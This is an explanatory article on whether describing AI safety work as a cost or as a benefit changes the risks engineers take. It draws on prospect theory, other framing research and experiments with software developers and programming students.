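# Gain and loss framing of AI safety work: does it change the risks engineers take?

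## What it means to present safety as a cost or as a benefit

Framing means presenting a choice or action in one way rather than another. Psychologists have studied it since the early 1980s, mostly by describing the same decision to two groups of people in different words and comparing what they choose. Companies that build artificial intelligence frame a choice whenever they talk about safety work, which is the testing, monitoring and extra training that keep a model from doing harm. Some people describe this work as a cost, in delay or lost capability, while others describe it as a benefit, in reliability or customers' trust. The question is whether the description changes how much risk machine learning engineers and their managers take with training runs and releases.

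### One decision in four wordings

Suppose a team has finished a model and can either run six more weeks of safety tests or ship it now. The tests would catch any serious flaw, and the repair would fit inside the six weeks. If the team ships now, there is a one-in-three chance that a flaw comes to light after release. The team would then have to withdraw the model and would lose eighteen weeks. (No real team has odds this clean. They are here to make the arithmetic work.) The team lead could put the choice to colleagues in any of these ways:

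- Schedule lost: "If we test, we lose six weeks. If we ship now, there is a one-in-three chance that we lose eighteen weeks and a two-in-three chance that we lose none."
- Schedule recovered: "A withdrawn release would put us eighteen weeks behind. If we test, we save twelve of those weeks. If we ship now, there is a two-in-three chance that we save all eighteen and a one-in-three chance that we save none."
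- Harm avoided: "If we test, we keep a dangerous flaw away from the people who use this model."
- Product improved: "If we test, we ship a more reliable model, and customers will trust it more."

The schedule-lost and schedule-recovered wordings describe the same outcomes. In both, testing leaves the team six weeks behind, and shipping leaves it six weeks behind on average. A colleague who cared only about outcomes would therefore make the same choice after hearing either one. The other two wordings mention users and customers, whom a count of weeks leaves out.

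### Risky-choice, attribute and goal framing

By the late 1990s, research on positive and negative wording had produced conflicting results. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) argued in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* that this was because researchers were using "framing" to mean three different manipulations, which probably worked through different mental processes.

In risky-choice framing experiments, people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. The experimenter describes both options as gains or both as losses, and measures willingness to take a risk. The standard example is the "Asian disease" problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. In it, an outbreak threatens to kill 600 people. One group of participants chose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. A second group had the same options, worded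 as 400 certain deaths or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) reports that 72% of the first group took the certain option, while 78% of the second group took the gamble. *Framing Effect* (Brohmer and von Götz) describes a replication with more than 6,000 participants in which 31 of 36 laboratories found this reversal and none found its opposite. The schedule-lost and schedule-recovered wordings copy this design, with weeks in place of lives.

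Attribute framing describes one feature of a thing by either its good or its bad proportion, and it doesn't require a gamble. In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie give the example that people accept a medical treatment more readily when told its five-year survival rate is 80% than when told its mortality rate is 20%. None of the team lead's four sentences works this way, but a test report easily could. A model that passes 97% of its safety tests also fails 3% of them, and a reviewer may think better of the model if the report gives the pass rate. That would change how safe the model seems to the reviewer, but not necessarily how much risk the reviewer is willing to take.

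Goal framing tries to persuade people to do something by describing either the benefits of doing it or the harms of not doing it. Druckman cites a 1987 experiment by Meyerowitz and Chaiken on breast self-examination. Women who read that skipping the examination lowers the chance of finding a treatable tumour were more likely to examine themselves than women who read that doing it raises the chance. The harm-avoided wording is an example of goal framing. Its loss-framed version would be "If we skip the tests, a dangerous flaw may reach the people who use this model," and a lead who says either sentence wants the tests to go ahead. Later meta-analyses, including those of O'Keefe and Jensen, found that such pairs of messages differ very little in persuasiveness, so the breast-examination result is a poor guide to the size of effect to expect.

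Evidence about one kind of framing is a poor guide to the effects of another. The finding that gain wording makes people cautious comes from choices between a sure thing and a gamble, with both options described as gains. It gives a manager little reason to expect that engineers will take fewer risks if they hear about the benefits of safety, because that message promotes only one option.

### Identical facts and different facts

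The typology doesn't specify whether the two messages contain the same information, and for AI safety this matters more than which of the three kinds of framing is used. Druckman separates two research traditions on this point. Equivalency framing uses logically equivalent statements, such as 5% unemployment and 95% employment. Emphasis framing stresses different considerations, which may all be true but aren't logically equivalent. In Druckman's example, people tend to support government spending on the poor when they hear that it helps the poor get ahead, and to oppose it when they hear that it raises taxes.

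In *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, Brugman (2025) reports from a systematic review that about nine in ten frames in political communication experiments were emphasis frames. Equivalence frames include changes of scale as well as gains and losses, so "six weeks late" and "thirty working days late" are equivalent frames.

One can tell the two apart by asking whether a listener who had one message could work out the other from it. A colleague can get from the schedule-lost wording to the schedule-recovered wording by subtraction, but can't work out "customers will trust it more" from a number of weeks. If the colleague already believed that customers would trust it more, the lead who says so is using an emphasis frame. Otherwise the lead is making a new factual claim, and a colleague who changes their mind may be responding sensibly to new information.

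Most talk of safety as a benefit changes the facts presented as well as the wording, so we can't estimate its effect from the disease problem. The 1981 result was remarkable because only the wording had changed. When the facts change too, the effect could be larger or smaller, depending on whether people believe the claim.

The field's vocabulary has the same ambiguity. An alignment tax, or safety tax, is any extra cost of making an AI system behave as people intend, compared with building it without that care. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) divides these costs into lost performance, development effort and time to deployment. The six weeks of tests are of the last type.

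The term "alignment tax" presents safety as a cost, but safety work can either reduce or improve a system's performance. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, put their measurements under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". *The case for a negative alignment tax* goes further and argues that safety techniques can make a system more useful overall. Whether they do has to be measured, and does not depend on how the effect is described.

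### Why "safety is a cost" comes closer to the classic experiments

Describing safety work as a cost resembles the laboratory choice between a sure loss and a gamble much more than describing it as a benefit does. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, holds that people value outcomes as changes from a reference point and tend to gamble when the alternative is a sure loss. A team that counts from its planned release date will see six weeks of testing as a sure loss, while shipping now offers a chance of losing nothing. The theory therefore predicts that more people will choose to ship after reading a description of schedule time as lost than after reading one that describes it as recovered.

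The usual complaint, "safety costs us six weeks," is shorter than the schedule-lost wording and leaves out the eighteen weeks. An experimenter spells out the gamble, but a colleague who hears only the complaint may not notice that there is one. Shipping then looks like a gain of six weeks with no risk. A colleague who chooses it for that reason has overlooked a risk, which calls for a different remedy than a taste for risk does.

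The size and direction of the framing effect depend on how fully the speaker describes each option. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* reports tests of 81 variants of the effect on 906 people online and 521 students. The usual pattern can grow, vanish or reverse, depending on whether the descriptions give only the positive half ("200 people will be saved"), only the negative half or both. If that carries over to engineering teams, a lead might remove much of the effect by giving both halves, as in "testing takes six weeks and saves twelve."

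The schedule-recovered wording works only if colleagues accept a withdrawn release as their starting point. They may instead start from the planned date, which has been on their calendars for months. Druckman distinguishes the frame in a message from the frame in a listener's thoughts, and a lead controls only the frame in the message.

Even exactly equivalent wordings can also tell a listener something. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage, and the argument takes two steps. Let C be some fact that bears on the decision, for instance that the lead privately thinks the tests are a waste of time. Suppose the lead can choose between wordings A and B, and is likelier to choose A when C is true than when it is false:

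P("A" | C) > P("A" | not-C)

By Bayes' rule, a listener who hears A should then think C more probable than a listener who hears B:

P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

Suppose C is equally likely to be true or false, and the lead uses the schedule-lost wording 80% of the time when C is true and 40% of the time when it is false. A colleague who hears "we lose six weeks" would be right to raise the probability of C to two in three, and one who hears the other wording would be right to lower it to one in four. Sher and McKenzie find strong evidence that speakers leak information in this way in attribute framing, but consider the importance of the leak less clear in risky choices. The leak may well be bigger in a company than in a laboratory, because colleagues know the lead and have reason to care what the lead wants.

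Public statements about AI safety in 2026 are mostly emphasis frames. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and justified the slowdown by the need to keep safeguards ahead of growing risks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* focused on squeezed margins and longer waits for new products. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that the frontier companies had all settled on "pacing", which it called a more anodyne term. None of these texts stated one set of outcomes in two equivalent ways.

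### The decisions, and who makes them

The decisions at issue, all of which come up in practice, are whether to start a training run, whether to continue or halt one, whether to skip or shorten tests, and whether to release a model. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats continuing a run as a separate decision and proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats deployment inside the company separately from deployment to the public.

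The engineer who knows most about a model often does not make the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The group can recommend deployment, more evaluation or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

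Staff do have power over quicker decisions. In the monitoring setup that OpenAI described in August, the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, the company expects them to pause the activity. Because a rule like that settles most of the question in advance, wording has less influence on the decision than it would in an open discussion of whether six weeks is too long.

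This division of labour makes it harder to apply laboratory results to companies. In the disease problem, the person who reads the wording also makes the choice. In a company, a frame that makes an engineer more cautious affects the decision only if the engineer's advice persuades an executive. The engineer may also write the memo that frames the choice for the executive, in which case the executive is the person to study.

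No known experiment has compared the choices machine learning practitioners make when the same training or release decision is worded in two ways. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work on human decision makers in general, on engineering students' biases about risk, and on AI models. The nearest test on professionals is Graf-Vlachy's *The Risk-Taking Software Engineer* (2023), a survey experiment on software developers, which notes that little research of this kind exists.

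An answer has to come from indirect evidence: prospect theory and the experiments behind it, studies of software engineers, trials of safety messages in other workplaces, and research on how people react to near misses, which are events that only luck kept from causing serious harm. Inoculation studies are also relevant because they test whether people hold on to a view better after seeing a weakened argument against it along with the refutation. Measurements of what safety work costs show when claims about its benefits are true. The record of AI companies covers the right people and decisions, but nobody there varied the wording while keeping everything else the same.

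## How prospect theory links a description to a taste for risk

Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to explain choices that economists' standard model got wrong. In the standard model, people judge an option by how well off each possible outcome would leave them, weighted by its probability. The wording of the options makes no difference because it doesn't change the outcomes. In prospect theory, wording can matter because it can shift the point from which people measure gains and losses.

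### The reference point and the two curves

*Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992), which sets out the later version of the theory, divides a decision into two phases. People first form a picture of the options, including which outcome counts as zero. They then value each option as pictured and choose the one they value most. The mathematics covers only the second phase, and Tversky and Kahneman concede that no formal theory of the first exists. Prospect theory can therefore predict what a team will do once it sees six weeks of tests as a loss, but not whether it will see them that way.

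The reference point is the outcome that counts as zero. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) write in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* that it is usually the state a person is used to, but that norms, expectations and hopes can also set it. A rival company's release date could be a reference point.

From there, a value function turns each gain or loss into a number:

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

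v(−x) = −2.25 · x^0.88 for a loss of x

The exponent is below 1, so each extra week gained or lost matters a little less than the one before it. For example, going from a ten-week delay to an eleven-week delay hurts less than going from no delay to a one-week delay. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to weigh more than a gain of the same size.

A weighting function then distorts the probabilities:

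w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c), with c = 0.61 for gains and c = 0.69 for losses

People behave as if small probabilities were larger than they are, and moderate and large ones smaller. A 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 4%, and a two-in-three chance gets about 56%. If a gamble brings outcome x with probability p and otherwise changes nothing, its overall value is the weight of that probability, w(p), times the value of the outcome, v(x).

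The constants are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts of money. Tversky and Kahneman trusted the shape of the curves more than the exact numbers, and the numbers describe choices about dollars rather than weeks. The calculations below show how the model works, but they don't measure how much a real team dislikes delay.

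### A release running six weeks late

Suppose a release is six weeks behind schedule. The team can drop a planned feature, which recovers two weeks for certain and leaves the safety tests intact. Or it can cut the tests short, which has a one-in-three chance of recovering all six weeks and a two-in-three chance of letting through a flaw that takes as long to repair as the team had saved. Both options recover two weeks on average.

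If the lead talks about weeks recovered, the model gives:

- Drop the feature: v(2) = 2^0.88 = 1.84
- Cut the tests: w(1/3) · v(6) = 0.336 · 4.84 = 1.63

The certain option wins. If the lead talks about weeks lost against the original date, dropping the feature means a certain delay of four weeks, and cutting the tests means a two-in-three chance of six:

- Drop the feature: v(−4) = −2.25 · 3.39 = −7.62
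- Cut the tests: w(2/3) · v(−6) = 0.564 · (−10.89) = −6.14

Now the gamble wins, because it feels less bad. The schedule is the same in both cases, and only the zero has moved.

The reversal comes from the bend in the value curve, which makes six weeks feel less than three times as big as two, and from the discount on middling probabilities. Loss aversion, probably the best-known part of prospect theory, does not cause the reversal in this model, though people often cite it as the reason for framing effects of this kind. Its factor of 2.25 multiplies both options in the loss version, so a different factor would leave the same winner.

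The example is the disease problem divided by a hundred, with two, four and six weeks in place of 200, 400 and 600 lives. Under these formulas, multiplying every outcome by the same number never changes the choice. The original respondents were students who answered brief questionnaires in class, 152 with the "saved" wording and 155 with the "die" wording. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) reports that some people gave conflicting answers when they saw both versions within a few minutes. When confronted with the conflict, they were puzzled but still wanted to keep both answers.

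Prospect theory predicts the same reversal, but more narrowly, for the previous section's team, which chose between six weeks of tests and a one-in-three chance of losing eighteen. With the weeks described as lost, testing is worth −10.9 and shipping −10.0. With the weeks described as recovered, testing is worth 8.9 and shipping 6.5. The loss wording barely favours shipping here because the chance of loss is one in three instead of two in three.

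A team that is already late may see its choices as losses however the lead words them. The 1981 paper describes a bettor who has lost $140 at the racetrack and is considering a $10 bet at 15 to 1 on the last race. A bettor who has accepted the loss sees a chance to win $140 at the risk of $10, while one who hasn't sees a chance to break even. Prospect theory predicts that the second bettor is more willing to bet, and long shots are in fact most popular on the last race of the day. By the same reasoning, engineers who still measure themselves against a deadline they have missed should be more willing to cut tests than engineers who have accepted a new one. A manager who wants caution might do better to reset the schedule openly than to reword the case for testing.

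### When the disaster is unlikely

Now change the risk. Cutting the tests brings no delay at all 99 times in 100, but one time in 100 it leads to a disaster that sets the company back 400 weeks, nearly eight years. The safe course costs four weeks for certain. The average loss is four weeks either way, as before, and everyone describes the outcomes as losses:

- Safe course: v(−4) = −7.62
- Cut the tests: w(0.01) · v(−400) = 0.0397 · (−438.5) = −17.4

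The model's team now strongly prefers the safe option. A certain delay of about ten weeks would feel as bad to the team as the gamble, so it would accept a delay two and a half times the average loss to avoid the risk. The students in the 1992 study were even more averse to a small chance of losing money. Their median answer treated a 1% chance of losing $400 as equal to a certain loss of $14, which is three and a half times the average loss.

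The effect of loss framing on risk-taking therefore depends on the odds. Tversky and Kahneman call the result the fourfold pattern. The table gives the shares of risk-seeking and risk-averse choices in their experiment, leaving out the neutral ones.

| | Probability of 10% or less | Probability of 50% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | 78% sought risk, 10% avoided it (as with lottery tickets) | 10% sought risk, 88% avoided it |
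| Losses | 20% sought risk, 80% avoided it (as with insurance) | 87% sought risk, 6% avoided it |

Twenty-two of the 25 students showed the whole pattern. With their median constants, the model predicts that people will gamble to avoid a certain loss when the gamble's probability of loss is above about one in four, and pay for protection when it is lower. This threshold is the same for stakes of any size, as long as the certain loss equals the average loss from the gamble.

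The prediction for rare disasters is much shakier than the prediction for coin flips, though. The weighting formula fits well only between about 5% and 95%, and Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether. If the team neglects the 1%, cutting the tests looks free and the four-week delay looks like pure waste. Nothing in the theory says which of the two will happen. (People who learn the odds from experience, instead of reading them in a memo, lean towards neglect.)

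There is also evidence against the reversal itself. Kühberger, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Perner pooled problems of the disease type in 1999 and found that the framing effect did not reverse at low probabilities, as the fourfold pattern implies it should. Prospect theory does not reliably predict whether talk of lost weeks will make a team reckless about a one-in-a-thousand accident.

### Is security hard to sell because it is a certain loss?

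In *How to Sell Security* (2008), the computer security expert Bruce Schneier drew the simpler lesson that security is hard to sell because people faced with losses tend to gamble. Buyers must choose between a small certain loss, the price of the product, and a large uncertain one, the damage from an attack, and they tend to risk the attack. Schneier says vendors know this from practice and keep trying to present their products as gains, with slogans about freeing customers to focus on their business and models of the return on investment. "But these never seem to work," he writes.

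Schneier's argument, if right, is bad news for anyone who hopes to promote AI safety by its benefits, but the experiment he cites is not enough to support it. People chose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000, and about 70% gambled. The fourfold pattern predicts that people will gamble over losses when the risk is 50%. Many of the attacks and accidents that security is meant to prevent are far less likely than that, and for small stated risks the same theory predicts that people overpay for protection. Kahneman and Tversky used this prediction to explain why insurance is attractive, whereas Schneier begins from the observation that people are reluctant to buy it.

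Schneier's conclusion could still be right for other reasons. Buyers may ignore a small risk entirely, as the 1992 paper allows. The risk may not be small, since a company that expects several serious attacks a year faces a chance of attack well above one in four. Security products also rarely remove a risk completely, which makes them worth less to buyers than one might expect.

That last point follows from the weighting curve. Cutting a probability from 1% to zero removes all its weight, but cutting it from 1% to 0.5% removes only about 37%. The team in the example above would accept about ten weeks of delay for tests that eliminated the 1% risk of disaster, but only a little over three weeks for tests that halved it. Kahneman and Tversky illustrate this with earthquake insurance that pays out only on odd days of the month. It costs half the premium and covers slightly more than half the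 days, yet most people find it unattractive.

Safety testing gives only partial protection against an AI model's flaws, because no test suite finds them all, and wording can hide this. In a study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, a vaccine that cut the chance of a disease from 20% to 10% was less appealing when described as effective in half of all cases than when described as fully effective against one of two equally likely virus strains. Likewise, a team lead would probably win more support for a test by saying that it rules out one named failure than by saying that it reduces the overall risk. The 1981 paper calls the sense of security from such wording an illusion, which makes the wording a drawback in a safety meeting.

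The strongest evidence against Schneier's pessimism concerns the word for the payment. Asked to choose between a certain loss of $50 and a 25% chance of losing $200, 80% of the people in another experiment by Slovic's group took the gamble. Yet only 35% refused to pay $50 for insurance against a 25% risk of losing $200. The money and the odds are the same. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that the insurance wording turns an uncompensated loss into the cost of protection, and that people mind costs less than losses. (The formulas do badly here: they put the two options almost exactly level, which fits neither figure.)

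Kahneman and Tversky's distinction between costs and losses complicates the contrast between safety as a cost and safety as a benefit. People mind a cost less than a loss, provided they can see what they are paying for. "We lose six weeks to testing" describes a loss, while "Six weeks of testing is what we pay to avoid an eighteen-week withdrawal" describes a cost, like an insurance premium. The usual phrase, "alignment tax", names a payment but leaves out what it buys. A lead who wants the tests to go ahead could keep calling them a cost and add what they help avoid.

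Schneier thinks using fear to sell security works but isn't very ethical. He prefers building security into products that people already want, as carmakers do, to selling it separately. In prospect theory's terms, a buyer who never sees a separate price has no separate loss to avoid. Likewise, a development team whose schedule includes the tests from the first day wouldn't see them as a separate loss, since the planned date already allows for them. But Financial Cryptography's *Selling Security using Prospect Theory. Or not* (2008) points out that suppliers don't build in what buyers don't value. Someone still has to decide to include six weeks of tests in the first schedule, and that person sees all the time they will take.

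### How large the effect is

The framing effect in the disease problem is among the more reliable findings in psychology, but it is smaller than the original figures suggest. In 1981, 72% of one group and 22% of the other took the certain option, a gap of 50 percentage points. The 1999 meta-analysis, which covered more than 40 studies of similar problems, found 63% and 41%, a gap of 22 points. In 2022 DeKay and colleagues varied almost everything about the problem at once, including what was at stake (lives, money, animals or crops), the size of the stakes (from a tenth of the original to ten times as much) and the probability (thirteen values). The average gap was about 26 points, so the wording changes the choice of roughly one person in four.

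Meta-analysts usually express the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation. The psychologist Anton Kühberger estimated it at 0.31 in 1998, from more than 100 studies with about 30,000 participants. Reviews like this can overstate an effect because journals are more likely to publish positive results. When Steiger and Kühberger corrected for that bias in a 2018 review, the estimate rose to 0.52. The Many Labs replication avoided this bias by publishing the results from all 36 of its laboratories, and found an effect of 0.60. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic found an effect of about the same size.

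These are averages over very different designs, and in the 2018 review the effect ranged from 0.16 to 0.91 depending on how researchers set up the task. Most of the choices were hypothetical. With real money, Kühberger and colleagues found the usual pattern for larger sums, but for small ones people took the risk under either wording. Skill with numbers offers little protection, which matters when engineers make the decisions, but whether software developers show the effect has to be tested on developers. Careful deliberation seems to shrink the effect, so a release review with a written agenda may be less open to framing than an informal conversation just before a launch.

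### Rival explanations

Fuzzy-trace theory, which Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd proposed in 1991, predicts the same reversal without prospect theory's curves, so even a robust framing effect doesn't prove prospect theory. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people choose by the gist of the options and hardly use the numbers. They reduce "200 people will be saved" to "some people will be saved", and the gamble to "some people will be saved or no one will be saved". Some is better than possibly none, so they take the certain option. In the loss version, the choice is between "some people will die" and "some people will die or no one will die", so the gamble looks better.

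Kühberger and Tanner found a way to separate the two theories in 2010. They deleted the part of the gamble in which nothing happens, so that it read only "a one-third probability that 600 will be saved". In prospect theory an outcome of zero has a value of zero, so deleting it should change nothing. In fuzzy-trace theory it should abolish the effect, because both options now boil down to "some will be saved". They gave 558 people four environmental problems, such as contaminated water and a disease in fish. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, report how many took the gamble:

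| Description of the gamble | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 30% | 61% |
| Zero outcome deleted | 52% | 48% |
| Only the zero outcome kept | 23% | 78% |

The effect disappeared where fuzzy-trace theory predicted it would. Zhou and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 1,119 people in China. In two further studies, they changed the probabilities and made one option better on average. The main findings held each time.

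This is strong evidence against prospect theory's explanation of the disease problem, but it doesn't refute the whole theory. Gist alone can't explain why the same students would gamble over a likely loss and insure against an unlikely one, since "some or none" describes both. In fuzzy-trace theory, people fall back on finer distinctions when the gist doesn't settle the choice, so the theory also needs something like an account of how people treat magnitudes. When Huizenga and colleagues (2023) fitted four models to individual choices, a hybrid model best described most people's choices.

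The psychologist David Mandel objects that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", just as "I have twenty dollars" doesn't rule out having twenty-five. On that reading, the certain option in the gain version is better than exactly 200 people saved, and the certain option in the loss version, "400 people will die", is worse than exactly 400 deaths. The two versions then describe different outcomes, so someone can answer them differently without being inconsistent. In Mandel's 2014 experiments, the effect disappeared when the options included the word "exactly". Chick, Reyna and Corbin replied in 2016 with experiments that removed the ambiguity and still found framing effects, so the "at least" reading probably explains only some of the results.

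Experiments with birds can test for a reference point without using words. Kühberger (2021), in *Risky choice framing by experience*, describes how Marsh and Kacelnik trained 14 starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven, and then let them choose between a certain four and an even chance of two or six. Four pellets are a gain to a bird that expects one and a loss to a bird that expects seven. The birds' choices shifted with their expectations much as people's do with wording, although other researchers dispute whether the birds were comparing gains with losses. If the result stands, it supports the idea of a reference point, but it doesn't show that wording can change one.

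For a team lead, the practical difference between these theories is whether a fuller description of the options helps. If the bend in the value curve causes the effect, a team that thinks in lost weeks will go on gambling however carefully the lead describes the options. If the cause is vague numbers and descriptions that give only half of each outcome, then giving both halves, as the previous section suggested, is an easy remedy. Druckman did this with the disease problem, telling people that 200 would be saved and 400 would die, and the framing effect disappeared. The evidence favours giving both halves, at least for choices with stated odds.

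### How much more losses weigh

Loss aversion did not affect the calculations above because each compared losses with losses or gains with gains. It matters when a single option has both, and presenting safety as a benefit creates such an option, because the team gives up six weeks and gets a more reliable product.

Estimates of loss aversion vary. In the 1992 experiment, people wanted an even chance of winning $202 before they would risk losing $100. In an earlier sample, most undergraduates refused to stake $10 on a coin toss unless they could win at least $30. A 2021 meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues found an average loss aversion coefficient of 1.955 across more than 600 estimates, slightly below the classic 2.25.

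Some researchers suspect that experimenters exaggerate loss aversion and framing by offering options with nearly equal average payoffs, where a slight preference can decide the choice. Zhou and colleagues still found the framing pattern when one option was worth about a fifth more than the other, but they did not measure loss aversion.

The 1992 data also show that the extra weight people put on losses depends on the reference point. When a gamble's possible loss grew by $30, people wanted its possible gain to grow by $62. The experimenters then added $70 to every outcome, so that nobody could lose anything. The extra weight disappeared, and people wanted only $29 more in the better outcome to make up for the same $30 reduction in the worse one.

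With a factor of 2.25, the promised gain in reliability makes up for the six-week delay for tests only if it feels as good as getting a release out fifteen weeks early. With the meta-analytic average, the figure is about thirteen weeks. If the tests were in the schedule from the start, the team has no delay to make up for, and a much smaller benefit is enough.

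## Whether software engineers show the framing effect

The late-release example in the previous section is adapted, with one change, from a real experiment. In *The Risk-Taking Software Engineer*, Lorenz Graf-Vlachy gave developers the same six-week delay and the same odds, but the risky option was to simplify the software's architecture rather than cut its tests. The wording shifted developers' choices in the direction prospect theory predicts, but most chose the safe option under both wordings.

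### Developers with a late project

Participants imagined that they had implemented some requirements wrongly and would miss a deadline by six weeks. The certain option was to drop non-essential features. The gamble was to simplify the architecture, which might lead to performance problems and save no time. One group read about the weeks they would recover, and the other about the delay that would remain.

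Graf-Vlachy wrote to 1,555 people who had contributed code to 29 Apache open-source projects. The invitation reached 1,390 of them and 124 finished the survey, a response rate of 8.9%. (Some wrote back to ask whether it was a scam.) In the gain version 7 of 63 developers gambled, and in the loss version 19 of 61 did, with p = 0.006. A 95% confidence interval for the difference is easy to work out:

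difference = 19/61 − 7/63 = 0.311 − 0.111 = 0.200

standard error = √(0.311 · 0.689/61 + 0.111 · 0.889/63) = 0.071

interval = 0.200 ± 1.96 · 0.071 = 0.06 to 0.34

The wording changed the choice of about one developer in five, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 34%. The best estimate is close to the 22 points that the 1999 meta-analysis found for people in general, so being a software developer doesn't seem to reduce the effect.

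The estimate may well be too high, though. Before the study, Graf-Vlachy guessed from introspection that 10% of participants would gamble under one frame and 30% under the other, and calculated that 124 participants would be enough to detect that gap. With so few people, a gap half as large would have reached statistical significance only about a third of the time, and small studies are more likely to be published when chance has enlarged the effect.

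Years of programming experience made no detectable difference to how often people gambled. Neither did any of five personality traits, once Graf-Vlachy corrected for the number of tests. This doesn't tell us whether experienced developers are harder to sway, because the analysis didn't test whether experience changes how people respond to wording.

These developers were unusually cautious. Only 21% gambled overall, and even in the loss version 69% took the certain option. This may be because the gamble meant simplifying an architecture to save time. Many experienced programmers distrust that shortcut, and performance problems can outlast the delay that led to them. Nobody has asked machine learning engineers whether they feel the same way about cutting safety tests, but if they do, most will refuse to cut them however the choice is worded.

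### Students with a late assignment

In *Sometimes You Just Gotta Risk It for the Biscuit*, Leinonen and Denny (2024) partly replicated the experiment with 853 students in a first-year programming course in New Zealand. The students imagined handing in a project six days late and losing 10% of the marks for each day. The safe option recovered two days, and the gamble had a one-in-three chance of recovering all six. In the gain version 190 of 381 students gambled (50%), and in the loss version 290 of 472 did (61%). The difference is about 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 5 to 18. The order of the options made no difference.

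The effect looks smaller than the one among developers, but the difference may be due to chance. The two estimates differ by 8 points, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

If the difference is real, the most likely cause is that both wordings in the students' version gave the date on which the project would be handed in. "You will recover 2 days" and "you will finish with a delay of 4 days" were each followed by a note in brackets saying that this meant submitting on the 14th. The developers had no such note and had to do the subtraction themselves. In experiments described in the previous sections, fuller descriptions reduced or eliminated the framing effect, and giving the same date with both wordings makes the descriptions somewhat fuller. A team lead could easily do the same by writing the resulting launch date next to each option.

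The students' explanations suggest that some of the effect comes from misreading. One student multiplied two days by 10% and chose the safe option because it seemed to lose only 20% of the marks. It would actually have lost 40%, the same as the gamble on average. The two days were the days recovered, so only someone who had read the gain version could easily make this mistake.

Students also gambled more often than developers under either wording, 56% against 21% overall. Leinonen and Denny suggest that this was because less was at stake in a course project than in a job, and because the course was unusually competitive, with grades deciding who got into the more popular engineering specialisations. Their change from weeks to days should have made students gamble less, since earlier research found that people take more risks over longer periods.

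The safe options also differed, which seems at least as important. The developers could play it safe by dropping some features that the project could do without, while the students had to start again from scratch. The students' gamble was to keep working on the code they had. One student wrote of lacking the "mental fortitude" to scrap everything. Students who gambled may have done so more because they disliked throwing away work than because they liked risk. Those who did better in the mid-term test, and those who enjoyed programming more, were also somewhat more likely to gamble, perhaps because they trusted themselves to fix the code.

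Across the two studies, differences in the options and in the people choosing were associated with a gap of about 35 points, while differences in wording were associated with a gap of 12 to 20. The 35-point gap doesn't come from random assignment, so it is only suggestive. Still, a manager who wants engineers to take the cautious option might have more success making that option less painful than describing it differently.

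### Costs, revenues and sure things

An older experiment comes closer to the contrast between safety as a cost and safety as a benefit. In 2009, Fogelström and colleagues had students act as decision makers who select requirements, the features and properties that a software product must have. According to Graf-Vlachy's summary, the students took more risks when the requirements were worded in terms of cost than in terms of revenue. This agrees with prospect theory if people treat costs as losses. But cost and revenue are different facts about a product, so this is emphasis framing.

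Kina, Tsunoda and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Decision Criteria of Software Developers Based on Prospect Theory*, tested a different part of the theory, the pull of certainty. They asked 20 open-source developers, who had 21 years of experience on average, to choose between tools for a ten-hour programming job. One tool always saved two hours. The alternatives saved more on average but might not work:

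| Alternative to a certain saving of 2 hours | Average saving | Developers who still took the certain 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of saving 5 hours, otherwise nothing | 2.5 hours | 65% |
| 70% chance of saving 4 hours, 30% chance of adding 1 | 2.5 hours | 70% |
| 90% chance of saving 6 hours, 10% chance of adding 4 | 5 hours | 65% |

In the last row, 13 of the 20 developers turned down a tool that was two and a half times as good on average, because of a one-in-ten chance that it would make things worse. Prospect theory with the 1992 constants gives the gamble a slightly higher value (2.15 against 1.84), so these developers were more cautious than the theory predicts. They answered much the same way when they imagined themselves as managers choosing a tool for a programmer.

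Kina and colleagues studied only 20 people and never varied the wording between gains and losses, but their results fit the caution of the Apache developers. They also tested choices with unknown odds, which is the usual situation with a new AI model. When a tool might save up to six hours or add one, with no probabilities given, 65% preferred a certain saving of two hours. When the worst case was that the tool did nothing, 55% chose the uncertain option. The possibility of losing time seems to have put them off more than the missing probabilities did.

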